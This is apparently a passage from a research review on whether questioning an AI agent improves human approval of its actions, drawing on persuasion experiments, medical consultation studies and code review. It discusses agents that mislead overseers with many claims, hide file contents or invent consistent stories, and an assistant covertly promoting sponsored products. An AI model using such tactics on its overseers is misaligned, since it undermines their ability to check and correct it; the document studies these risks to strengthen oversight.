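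Questioning an agent may still be useful when its answers aren't. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that questions from an AI monitor made agents less likely to complete an unwanted side task, although the agents' answers added no consistent evidence.

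## Does a conversation persuade people more than a written case?

An agent's answers can change an overseer's mind whether or not they are true. If people simply find a conversation more convincing than a written case, letting overseers question an agent would raise the approval rate for both harmful and harmless proposals. Most experiments on this measure how far people's political opinions move, because researchers can do that without deciding which opinion is right.

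### A chat against a page of text

The two main experiments reached different results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far UK adults agreed with a political statement before and after an AI model tried to persuade them in a chat. Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of chatting with it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in the United States, on immigration and on what teachers may discuss in school.

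| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (all conditions) | 76,977 in three experiments | 1,862 on immigration, 1,819 on schools |
| Models in this comparison | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of conversation | Two to ten turns, seven on average | Six turns |
| Shift after a fixed message | About 7 points out of 100 | Roughly 2.5 to 4 points |
| Extra shift from conversation | 2.9 points (GPT-4o), 3.6 points (GPT-4.5) | No clear difference |

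Sample size probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the two studies. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would probably have detected a three-point gap, although the studies measured opinions on different scales.

A likelier explanation is that the conversations differed in how much they added to the written case. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each chat and each written message, the summaries overlapped heavily, so the chats mostly made the same case as the messages, but in pieces. They also tried conversations in which GPT-4 offered no arguments and drew out participants' own reasons for changing their minds. This was often the least persuasive of their four approaches. They caution that longer conversations might have a larger effect. A model can also bring up many more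 facts in seven turns than in 200 words.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, recruited Americans who leaned one way or the other on whether to admit fewer immigrants, and tried to move them towards the middle. One group of 277 read a list of arguments, and another group of 287 chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list. Both groups moved towards the middle. The readers moved slightly further, but the difference was not significant.

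The people who chatted enjoyed it more and felt that the AI had better addressed their individual concerns. Neither feeling predicted who changed their mind once Walter accounted for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source. An overseer could also leave a conversation feeling that the agent had answered their worries when it had told them only what a good written request would have included.

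In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also held the facts constant, presenting the same five facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. Chatbot users rated the experience most highly and came to see the topic as more important. But people were poor judges of how much they would remember. Game players rated their own learning lower than essay readers rated theirs, yet scored higher on a quiz a day later.

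A chat usually persuades people more than a fixed text when researchers let it go beyond that text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. On public policy and investments, the chat influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, which included signing a petition and staking a small bonus. The results for health supplements were mixed, and on one measure a version of the chat did worse than the cards.

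One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had a hidden goal but no such instructions. On public policy, the version with instructions used these tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the other in 8.8%, but the two were about equally persuasive. An overseer who watched only for manipulative tactics could therefore miss most of an agent's influence.

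*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) separates the effect of chatting from the effect of the AI's goal. Shoppers chose from a set of products, a fifth of which were sponsored. They picked a sponsored product 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search page and 26.8% with a chat assistant that only listed sponsored products first, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure was 40.7% when the assistant promoted those products while hiding that it was doing so, and about 61% when it promoted them without hiding it.

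The chat format therefore made little difference unless the assistant was trying to sell something. An agent that answers questions by reporting what it did may be no more persuasive to an overseer than a written request with the same contents. The danger is greater with an agent whose training rewarded it for winning approval, because a conversation lets it add to its case.

### More claims, fewer of them true

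Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims an AI model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Each additional claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values.

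The same instruction made the models less accurate. For the newer of two GPT-4o versions, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

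This is awkward for an overseer, because a careful questioner hopes for a detailed answer. Suppose the overseer asks whether it is safe to send report.csv, and the agent replies with a dozen details about the auditor, the file format and the supplier agreements. The overseer will probably find this more convincing than a single sentence, even if three of the details are wrong and none concerns the invoice rows.

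A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether the volume of text matters. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and were almost instant. The AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, its advantage over them was still 4.1 points.

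The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to just under 10, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with the limited AI had about as many turns as before, so people leaving early didn't cause the drop.

The experiment had no group that read a fixed message, so it can't show whether a conversation limited in this way would still persuade people more than a written case. It does suggest that capping the length of an agent's answers in the approval software could be a simple safeguard. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so either one could explain the result. A cap would work for a question like "Which files did you build it from?", which needs only a short list, but a short reply to "Why is this necessary?" might leave out a real problem.

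### Right answers persuade too

Persuasion can be useful. An overseer who wrongly suspects a harmless action should change their mind when the agent explains it, and a conversation that led them to do so would raise the legitimate approval rate. The value of persuasion depends on whether people accept true answers more readily than false ones.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

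| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

People could distinguish Claude's right advice from its wrong advice to some extent, choosing the answer it recommended 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. But many would have chosen the right answer without help, so the comparison with people who worked alone is more informative. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, talking to Claude would improve accuracy overall only if it were right more than about 55% of the time (15.1 ÷ (12.2 + 15.1)).

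An ordinary agent would easily meet that standard, because most of its proposals are harmless and most of its answers about them are probably true. But its answers could improve the overseer's average accuracy and still make the few harmful proposals harder to stop.

With each question, the quiz takers became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer from Claude, while their acceptance of right answers did not decline significantly. People who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. However, the quiz takers met a misleading argument on about half the questions, whereas an overseer might see hundreds of honest answers before a false one.

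The study had no fixed-message group either, so it shows the effect of a persuasive partner but not how much of that effect came from the conversation. A second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, produced the same pattern, with a gain of 8.3 points from right advice and a loss of 17.5 from wrong advice. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) similarly tested persuasion in both directions, with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing their belief as at reducing it.

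Warning people about a speaker reduces the speaker's influence, but it can also make good advice less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 people talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The model's corrections had 28% less effect on people who had first read that it was biased against their party. A notice telling overseers not to trust the agent's answers might lead them to reject some legitimate actions, and the agent would probably keep most of its influence.

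### Explanations that are cheap to check

Research on AI advice has found the same problem with explanations, which developers hoped would help people notice when a system was wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice when it was right, but also when it was wrong, which is called overreliance.

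*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports an exception. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. For a hard maze, an explanation that made the suggested route easy to check reduced overreliance, because following the marked path took much less work than solving the maze. For an easy maze, it made little difference, since people could check the answer almost as quickly without it. Explanations that were hard to follow also helped less. People relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right.

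These results suggest judging an agent's answer by how much work it saves the overseer in checking. To check "The auditor needs this file to complete the review," the overseer would have to contact the auditor. To check "Columns A to D hold one row per invoice, copied from the March folder," the overseer could compare it with the file in a few seconds. Both answers might be true, but the overseer could more easily catch an error in the second.

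Putting an explanation in a conversation doesn't by itself make it easier to check. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard explaining an AI system's advice on loan applications with an assistant that people could question about the advice. People with the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly relied too much on the system's advice. A version of the assistant built on a large language model made the overreliance worse.

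This is one of the closest comparisons to the choice between reading a written request and questioning the agent. The researchers suggest that both displays made people think they understood the system better than they did. The assistant was explaining another system's prediction, though, and participants had no log or file to check the explanations against.

### Being the one who asks

An overseer who questions an agent has more control than the audience in a persuasion experiment. The overseer can choose the subject, refuse to change it and stop when satisfied. The experiments comparing a conversation with fixed material gave participants different amounts of this control.

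| Experiment | How far people could steer the conversation |
|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Very little, because GPT-4 led the exchange and asked the follow-up questions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, Walter, Akbulut and colleagues | Partly, because people could type anything but the model kept pursuing its own goal |
| Alavi and colleagues | Largely, because people could ask questions and set the order, although the chatbot always covered all five facts |
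| He and colleagues | Largely, because the assistant existed to answer questions about the advice |

In the political experiments, people also had no particular reason to probe. They lost nothing by agreeing with a weak argument, while an overseer has to live with the results of the action. Claude still often misled the quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues, who had money at stake. The judges in the consultancy experiments described earlier had a reason to probe and controlled the questions, yet skilled consultants persuaded many of them to accept wrong answers.

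Research on job interviews gives another reason to doubt that control over the questions is enough. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) studied interviews in which the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. Students predicted two other students' grades for a term from background information, including earlier grades, and also interviewed one of the two. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they interviewed.

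In some interviews, the person answering secretly followed a system that produced random answers. The interviewers formed their impressions just as confidently as they did after real interviews. Dana and colleagues suggest that people can make sense of almost anything an interviewee says, and that the resulting impression distracts them from better information. People who only watched a random interview were almost as prone to this. In another of their studies, people said they would rather have a random interview than none at all.

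An overseer could make the same mistake with a log. Suppose the log shows that the agent read the raw invoices just before it created report.csv. This is good evidence, but an overseer might give it less weight after a fluent exchange with the agent about what auditors usually need. The comparison with interviews is imperfect, because interviewers were predicting someone's future performance, whereas an overseer can often ask about something that has already happened and then check the answer.

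People are also poor at judging from an answer alone whether someone is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special aids or training. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Interviewers do much better when they have evidence and use it carefully. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each interview a mock suspect who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. All the trainees had some evidence about the case. Half had learned to hold it back at first, ask for the suspect's account, and then ask specific questions that covered the evidence without revealing it. The trained half judged correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the rest.

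The method works because a guilty suspect doesn't know what the interviewer knows. A suspect who hears at the start that a witness saw them in the room can invent a harmless reason for being there, but if they deny being there before they hear about the witness, they have already contradicted the evidence. An innocent suspect usually has no reason to deny it.

An overseer with an independent record could ask questions in the same order. If the log shows that the agent read a vendor's note, the overseer could start with "What did you read before you made report.csv?", then ask whether any of it contained instructions, and only then bring up the log entry. If the agent leaves out the note or denies reading it, the overseer has found a false or incomplete answer without judging how sincere it sounds. Mentioning the log entry first would give the agent the fact it needs to build a consistent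 story.

Agents differ from suspects in ways that could weaken the method. An agent may be able to read the same log, or may lose track of a file it opened hours earlier. A contradiction therefore wouldn't prove that the agent was hiding something, but it would still justify holding the action until someone had opened the file.

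## What do medical consultations show about approval by conversation?

Doctors often have to make a decision about a patient they haven't seen, relying on a colleague who has. They can question that colleague freely, much as an overseer could question an agent. Researchers can later compare what the colleague said with the patient's medical record. The record includes laboratory results and other facts that don't depend on anyone's memory, but it isn't fully independent because the clinicians treating the patient write much of it.

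### Phoning for permission to use an antibiotic

The closest parallel to an approval step is prior approval, or preauthorisation, for antibiotics. Heavy antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria, so many hospitals restrict certain drugs. A doctor who wants to use a restricted drug has to contact the hospital's antimicrobial stewardship team, often by phone, describe the patient and get permission.

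*Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2006) checked such calls against patients' records and found a clinically important inaccuracy in 39% of them (95% confidence interval 31% to 48%). A caller might be wrong, for example, about which antibiotics the patient was already taking. The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high when a surgical team made the call, and also about twice as high when an infectious-disease fellow (a doctor training in the specialty) took the call instead of a pharmacist. Pharmacists may have asked better questions, but they may also have received different kinds of call.

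*Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2007) examined whether inappropriate recommendations were more common when callers gave inaccurate information. A panel of experts reviewed case summaries drawn from the records behind 200 calls. For 163 of the calls, the panel agreed on whether the stewardship team's recommendation was inappropriate. After adjustment for other differences between the calls, the odds of an inappropriate recommendation were 2.2 times as high when the caller had given inaccurate information, and 7.5 times as high when the inaccuracy was in microbiology data, such as which bacteria the laboratory had found.

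Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so these figures don't mean 2.2 or 7.5 times as many inappropriate recommendations. If 20% of recommendations after accurate calls were inappropriate (odds of one to four), an odds ratio of 2.2 would mean an increase to about 35%, and a ratio of 7.5 an increase to about 65%.

The experts' most common objection was that the patient didn't need antimicrobial treatment. An approver can reason soundly and still approve unnecessary treatment. Suppose a surgeon misreads an old result and says that a patient's blood sample grew a resistant bacterium. The approver asks about fever, kidney function and allergies, gets correct answers, and approves a powerful drug the patient doesn't need. Asking whether the surgeon is sure about the blood sample doesn't help, because the surgeon believes the claim. An approver who only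 questions the requester will therefore accept such errors, but could correct them by reading the laboratory report.

An overseer has the same problem with an agent that wrote the wrong table to report.csv and never looked at the result. Linkin and colleagues advise both parties to confirm critical data before using it in a decision. Only inaccuracies in microbiology data were clearly associated with bad recommendations, so an approver with time to check one thing should probably check the microbiology data. In the invoice example, the equivalent check is of the file's contents.

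Neither study compared phone calls with written requests. The surgeon might have copied the same wrong result onto a form, so the findings are evidence against relying on the requester's account, whether spoken or written.

### Reviewing the prescription later

A hospital can also let a doctor start an antibiotic and discuss it afterwards. In *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019) compared this later review with preauthorisation in a trial of 2,692 patients at four hospitals in North Carolina. Two hospitals began with preauthorisation and two with later review, and they swapped after six months.

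The hospitals refused to make patients wait for a first dose, mainly because their leaders thought doctors would object to restrictions. So the researchers tested a weaker form of preauthorisation, in which a pharmacist had to approve the drug after the first dose. In the other arm, the pharmacist reviewed the prescription after about three days. Pharmacists in both arms could read the patient's record and contact the doctor.

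| | Approval after the first dose | Review after about three days |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory culture results available | 27.7% | 52.8% |
| Pharmacist phoned the doctor | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Pharmacist spoke to the doctor in person | 10.6% | 1.9% |
| Pharmacist used the medical record alone | 57.9% | 32.3% |
| Antibiotic judged inappropriate | 20.4% | 41.0% |
| Doctor followed all of the pharmacist's advice | 64.1% | 53.5% |

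Later review seems better at finding problems, and it involved more conversation. Antibiotic use also fell during the later-review arm, from 965 to 925 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days compared with the same months a year earlier, but hardly changed during the preauthorisation arm.

This can't be attributed to the conversations, though. After three days, a pharmacist was almost twice as likely to have culture results, which can show that a patient doesn't need a broad antibiotic. The pharmacists also decided which prescriptions were inappropriate, and nobody checked their judgments. The researchers didn't assign the hospitals at random, and one hospital ran short of one of the drugs partway through. Anderson and colleagues also cite two earlier studies at large academic hospitals with opposite results. Antibiotic use rose in one after the hospital moved from preauthorisation to later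 review, while later review reduced it in the other.

Reviewing a decision later makes sense for antibiotics because a doctor can stop the drug on the third day. An overseer could similarly let an agent start a long job and review it when there is more evidence. But the overseer can't recall invoice rows after the agent has sent them to an auditor.

In the trial's survey, 25 of the 80 doctors who answered the question also said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. Only about half of the doctors surveyed responded, so the true share could be higher or lower. Users of coding agents can avoid the conversation more easily by switching off approval prompts, and making it compulsory would give them another reason to do so.

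### Spoken and written advice

*Verbal Communication With Providers Improves Acceptance of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions* (Morton, Curzake and colleagues, 2016) reviewed a year of advice from the antimicrobial stewardship team at a veterans' hospital in Providence, Rhode Island. When the team wanted to change a patient's treatment, it either spoke to the doctor or left a note in the electronic record with the clinical facts and its reasons. Doctors accepted 86.2% of 152 spoken recommendations and 68.0% of 391 written ones.

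Some of this gap exists because doctors didn't see the notes. A third of the notes that doctors failed to act on were still unsigned, so the doctors had probably never read them. Leaving those out raises acceptance of written advice to about 76%, still ten percentage points below the figure for spoken advice. But whether advice was spoken or written depended largely on which member of the team was working, and some may have given more convincing advice than others.

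Morton and colleagues measured how often doctors took the advice, but not whether patients did better as a result. Speaking to doctors probably helped patients if the team was usually right, but it would also have made doctors more likely to follow any wrong advice. The higher acceptance rate is evidence that speaking influenced doctors, just as a chat changed people's opinions more than a fixed text did in the experiments.

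More conversation doesn't always bring more agreement. In the North Carolina trial, doctors followed the advice less often in the arm with more phone calls, but the advice also differed between the arms. Pharmacists who reviewed a prescription after three days mostly recommended stopping a drug or switching to a narrower one, while those who reviewed it after the first dose more often suggested a different dose, which a doctor may find easier to accept.

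A doctor on the phone can't overlook the message, which is an advantage of speaking. But the stewardship team started these conversations, and an inattentive overseer is unlikely to start one with an agent.

### Asking without opening the record

Doctors also ask one another for informal advice, known as a curbside consultation, in which the specialist answers without seeing the patient. *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (Burden et al., 2013) tested how well this works at a public hospital in Denver. The advisers were hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients. They could ask as many questions as they liked but couldn't open the patient's record, like an overseer who can question an agent but has no log or file to check.

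Within a few hours, a different hospitalist carried out a formal consultation on the same patient. The second hospitalist started out knowing only who the patient was and what the first had been asked, then examined the patient and read the record. The two then met and compared their findings and advice. The study covered 47 patients.

In 24 of the 47 curbside consultations (51%), the information was inaccurate, incomplete or both, even after the hospitalist's questions. The formal consultation led to different advice for 26 patients (55%) and changed the care of 28 (60%). The second number is larger because the formal consultation sometimes uncovered a problem that nobody had asked about. (The abstract gives 60% as the share of patients for whom the advice differed, but the detailed results show that it is the share whose care changed.)

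| Result of the formal consultation | Curbside information accurate and complete (23 patients) | Curbside information inaccurate or incomplete (24 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Different advice | 7 (30%) | 19 (79%) |
| Any change in care | 6 (26%) | 22 (92%) |
| Major change in care | 0 | 10 (42%) |

Two doctors can disagree even when they have the same facts, as they did about seven of the 23 patients whose information was sound. This probably explains some of the disagreement about the patients whose information was faulty or incomplete. Complicated patients may also be harder both to describe and to treat. Even so, all ten major changes in care followed a faulty or incomplete account.

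In one case, a doctor asked only when to order another chest X-ray for a patient with low oxygen. The formal consultation showed that the patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a bacterium resistant to several drugs, and the hospitalist changed the antibiotics. An overseer could make a similar mistake by carefully questioning an agent about the auditor's address when the danger is in the attachment.

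The hospitalists asked at least three questions in 39 of the 47 curbside consultations. Burden and colleagues found no association between the number of questions and whether the information was accurate and complete. Questions may still help, because hospitalists may ask more of them when an account is confusing, which could hide any benefit, and 47 consultations are too few to rule out a moderate one. The hospitalists' belief that a patient needed a formal consultation didn't predict inaccurate or incomplete information either. Overseers may likewise be unable to tell from a conversation when they need to look at the evidence.

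Sometimes neither doctor has the missing information. *Generalist-to-specialist diagnostic consultations in a tertiary hospital* (2026) examined 123 consultations that fell short of its criteria. In 12, the generalist hadn't gathered enough information from the patient, and in 39, the generalist hadn't properly carried out or interpreted tests. A specialist can't learn the result of a missing test by asking about it, but can ask the generalist to run it, much as an overseer can tell an agent to open a file it hasn't read.

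Requesters may also think they have prepared better than they have. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, surveyed internal-medicine doctors, who often ask for curbside advice, and the infectious-disease specialists who give it. The internal-medicine doctors said they reviewed the relevant material before asking, but the specialists thought they did so less reliably. Only 90 of 398 people replied, and unlike Smyth and colleagues, who studied agents, Gwiazdon and Stead didn't check either group's account against what the requesters had opened.

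### Questions and read-back at handover

Clinicians routinely ask questions when one hands over patients to another at the end of a shift or week. *Handover patterns*, an observational study of intensive-care physicians, counted about four questions per handover and found only two of 40 handovers in which the incoming doctor asked none.

Experience seems to change what people ask more than how much they ask. Rayo, Mount-Campbell and colleagues (2014) analysed 133 handovers in three intensive-care units. Clinicians with more training interrupted less, but a larger share of their interruptions were questions meant to detect a mistaken assessment or action. People at every level asked these questions in the least assertive way, which contributed to misunderstandings. An overseer who asked "I assume the file is fine?" would be similarly unassertive, whereas "Which columns are in the file?" is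 harder to dismiss.

Counting questions can be misleading. *A tailored e-learning program to improve handover* describes a course that taught ambulance crews to give more structured reports to emergency departments. Afterwards, emergency staff asked questions in more of the handovers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the questions cleared up uncertainty or showed that staff hadn't been listening, and they note that crews can become frustrated when they have to repeat themselves.

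A conversation can also fail because the listener misinterprets accurate information. *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of Factors Relevant to Ideal Specialty Consultations* (2022) found that participants distinguished this problem from inaccurate and incomplete information. One remedy is read-back, in which the listener repeats the message so that the speaker can correct any misunderstanding.

I-PASS, a widely used method for handing over patients, has five steps. The first four cover how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a to-do list, and plans for what might go wrong. In the last step, read-back, the receiver briefly repeats the information and can then ask questions (Shahian, 2021, *I-PASS handover system*). Shahian writes that most handovers have traditionally lacked this step, although it is standard practice in aviation and nuclear power.

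Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied the I-PASS handoff program at nine hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. After the hospitals introduced it, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

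This is a large improvement, but read-back was only a small part of what changed. The hospitals also standardised their written handover documents, trained staff in communication, had senior doctors observe handovers, and ran a campaign to keep the programme going. The better documents might explain as much of the improvement as the better conversations. The study also compared hospitals before and after the change, so other safety work could have contributed.

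Shahian discusses a later randomised trial in six children's intensive-care units in Argentina. Staff followed the handover method more closely and spent about 80 seconds longer on each patient, but the rate of preventable injuries was the same with and without it, at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital. The trial could have missed a reduction of up to about a quarter. Shahian thinks such units were already unusually careful, which would leave less room for improvement, and considers the overall case for I-PASS overwhelming. That case is for the whole package, so it is little evidence of how useful read-back would be by itself.

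In an approval step, an overseer could write, "So you will send the auditor a file that contains only totals." If the agent had proposed something else, it could correct the overseer before approval. But this read-back checks only that both sides mean the same thing, so an agent that was mistaken about the file's contents or was hiding rows in it would still confirm the sentence.

### Starting with a form

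In medicine too, written requests can lack information the reader needs. Patterson and Wootton (2013), in *A web-based telemedicine system for low-resource settings 13 years on*, surveyed users of a charity's service that lets health workers in poorer countries send cases to specialists elsewhere. The specialists said the referral information was inadequate in 30% of their 108 replies. They most often cited missing clinical details, followed by poor images or test results.

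In four replies, the specialist didn't know enough about conditions where the patient was, which can lead to sound advice that nobody can follow. Health workers couldn't follow the specialists' advice in 16% of cases, and three quarters of those who explained why said that the necessary tests or procedures weren't available locally. A specialist could have learned this by asking, but a box on the form could also have supplied it. The service let people describe cases in free text, and Patterson and Wootton suggest a more structured form.

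The health workers who asked for help often didn't share the specialists' doubts. In 17 cases where the specialist thought the information was inadequate and the health worker replied to the survey, 76% of the health workers found the advice helpful. Specialists can sometimes give useful advice based on incomplete information, but the health workers may also have been unable to tell when missing information had made the advice worse.

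One hospital in Vietnam combines a form with conversation. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems*, describe its procedure for restricted drugs, including carbapenems, which doctors use against severe resistant infections:

1. The doctor completes an order form and sends it to a clinical pharmacist.
2. The pharmacist assesses the form online.
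3. If the pharmacist disagrees with the order, the two of them discuss it.
4. The pharmacist signs the final form, and the hospital dispenses the drug.

In emergencies and outside working hours, a department head can approve the drug, and the pharmacist assesses the form on the next working day.

The pharmacists recommended 129 changes across 473 forms, so at least 344 forms (73%) led to no recommendation. If every order had required a conversation, staff would have spent much of their time on these forms. Most recommendations concerned the dose, and doctors accepted 59% of those, but they accepted only two of 14 recommendations to switch antibiotics.

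Filtering by form can miss mistakes, because a pharmacist has no reason to start a discussion when a form is wrong but plausible. Doctors also bypassed the procedure by sending 58 forms after the patient had already received the drug and never sending another 38 online. Software that holds an agent's action until the overseer decides prevents this. Pham and colleagues showed that a hospital can reserve discussion for disagreements, but they had no comparison group, so their study does not show that this catches as many mistakes as discussing every order.

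### How clinicians differ from agents

The doctor asking for an antibiotic and the specialist approving it usually both want the patient to recover. They share much of their training, so the specialist knows which facts matter and can recognise an answer that makes no medical sense. Both have professional duties and may be liable for a mistake. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and its overseer may know little about the command it proposes.

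Clinicians' interests sometimes diverge. *The Inappropriate Consult* reports interviews in which junior doctors said that senior colleagues sometimes requested consultations out of fear of liability, and that overworked teams used them to hand off difficult patients. Doctors who chose another antibiotic to avoid a pharmacist weren't cooperating fully either. But most of the inaccurate phone calls were probably honest mistakes. If so, they show how much can go wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the approver.

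Other differences favour questioning an agent. A doctor on the phone may be answering from memory between patients, while an agent can reopen a file and quote from it before it replies. The answer is also easier to check. An overseer can often open the file in a few seconds, whereas the hospitalists in Denver needed a second doctor and a physical examination to discover what the first conversation had missed.

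## What does code review show about questioning an author?

Software teams already approve changes through conversation, and AI agents now write many of those changes. In code review, an author submits a change, usually called a pull request, with a description of what it does. A reviewer reads the edited lines, called the diff, and leaves written comments. The author answers them, revises the code, or both. Someone with permission then merges the change into the project or closes the request without merging.

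Code review is an approval step in which the reviewer can question the author. The change stays on hold while they discuss it, which most approval prompts for single commands don't allow. The reviewer can also read the whole change, whereas a doctor giving advice by phone has only the caller's account.

### Do meetings find what reading misses?

Before code review moved online, many companies held inspections, in which several reviewers read a document or program separately and then met to discuss it. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues describe two conflicting results from AT&T in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. In Votta's study of 20 design inspections, only about 5% of the defects first came up at the meeting. A later study of more than 100 code inspections found an average of 33%, with individual meetings ranging from 0% to 80%.

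McCarthy and colleagues went back to the field notes from the code inspections. In the 40% of inspections with usable notes, only 30% of the defects first found at a meeting came from a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others because the meeting made them look at the code again. Some developers also used the first reading only to prepare and left the search for defects to the meeting, which would make meetings look more productive.

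The researchers divided 21 graduate students into teams of three to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second look. The teams inspected a specification for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known defects, and one for a car's cruise control, which had 26. Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours.

| Method | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, then meet | Read alone without recording defects | Meet to find defects |
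| Search, then meet | Search for defects alone | Meet to pool the defects and find more |
| Search twice | Search for defects alone | Search again alone |

In the completed experiment, which added 27 professional developers, teams that never met found more defects than teams that met. Their whole advantage came from the second phase, when people who searched again on their own found more new defects than people who held a meeting.

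Johnson and Tjahjono (1998) ran a separate experiment with 24 groups of three, reported in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* With meetings, groups spent significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects. They were better at removing false alarms (reported defects that weren't real), and participants preferred having meetings. Porter and Johnson then re-analysed the two experiments together in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* and found many striking similarities.

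If the same holds for approvals, discussion would mainly help overseers drop mistaken objections to harmless proposals. That would raise the legitimate approval rate but do little to lower the unsafe approval rate. An overseer with five spare minutes might catch more problems by rereading the file than by discussing it.

In McCarthy and colleagues' experiment, reviewers could question only one another, because the people who wrote the specifications did not take part. An author can supply facts that no reviewer has, such as which alternatives they tried and why they abandoned them.

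### What reviewers want to know

Code review is for more than finding defects. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), most of the problems that reviews fix concern how easy the code will be to change later. Understanding the code is among the most frequent topics of discussion. These discussions are usually short, with open-source requests receiving only two or three comments on average.

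In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) take seven information needs that Pascarella and colleagues identified in 900 review threads and ask which of them an agent's log could meet. The questions below are illustrations.

| What the reviewer needs | Possible question | What the log offers |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether another solution would be better | "What else did you try?" | Edits the agent discarded and the checks it ran afterwards |
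| To confirm they have understood the change | "So this now skips empty rows?" | The agent's stated reasoning before the edit |
| The reason for the change | "Why did you remove this check?" | The agent's stated reasoning before the edit |
| The surrounding code | "What else uses this function?" | Files the agent read and search results it never opened |
| To know whether the change is necessary | "What goes wrong without it?" | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit |
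| Specialist knowledge | "Who understands this part of the system?" | Nothing |
| To know whether to split the change | "Could this be two requests?" | Which edits served which part of the task |

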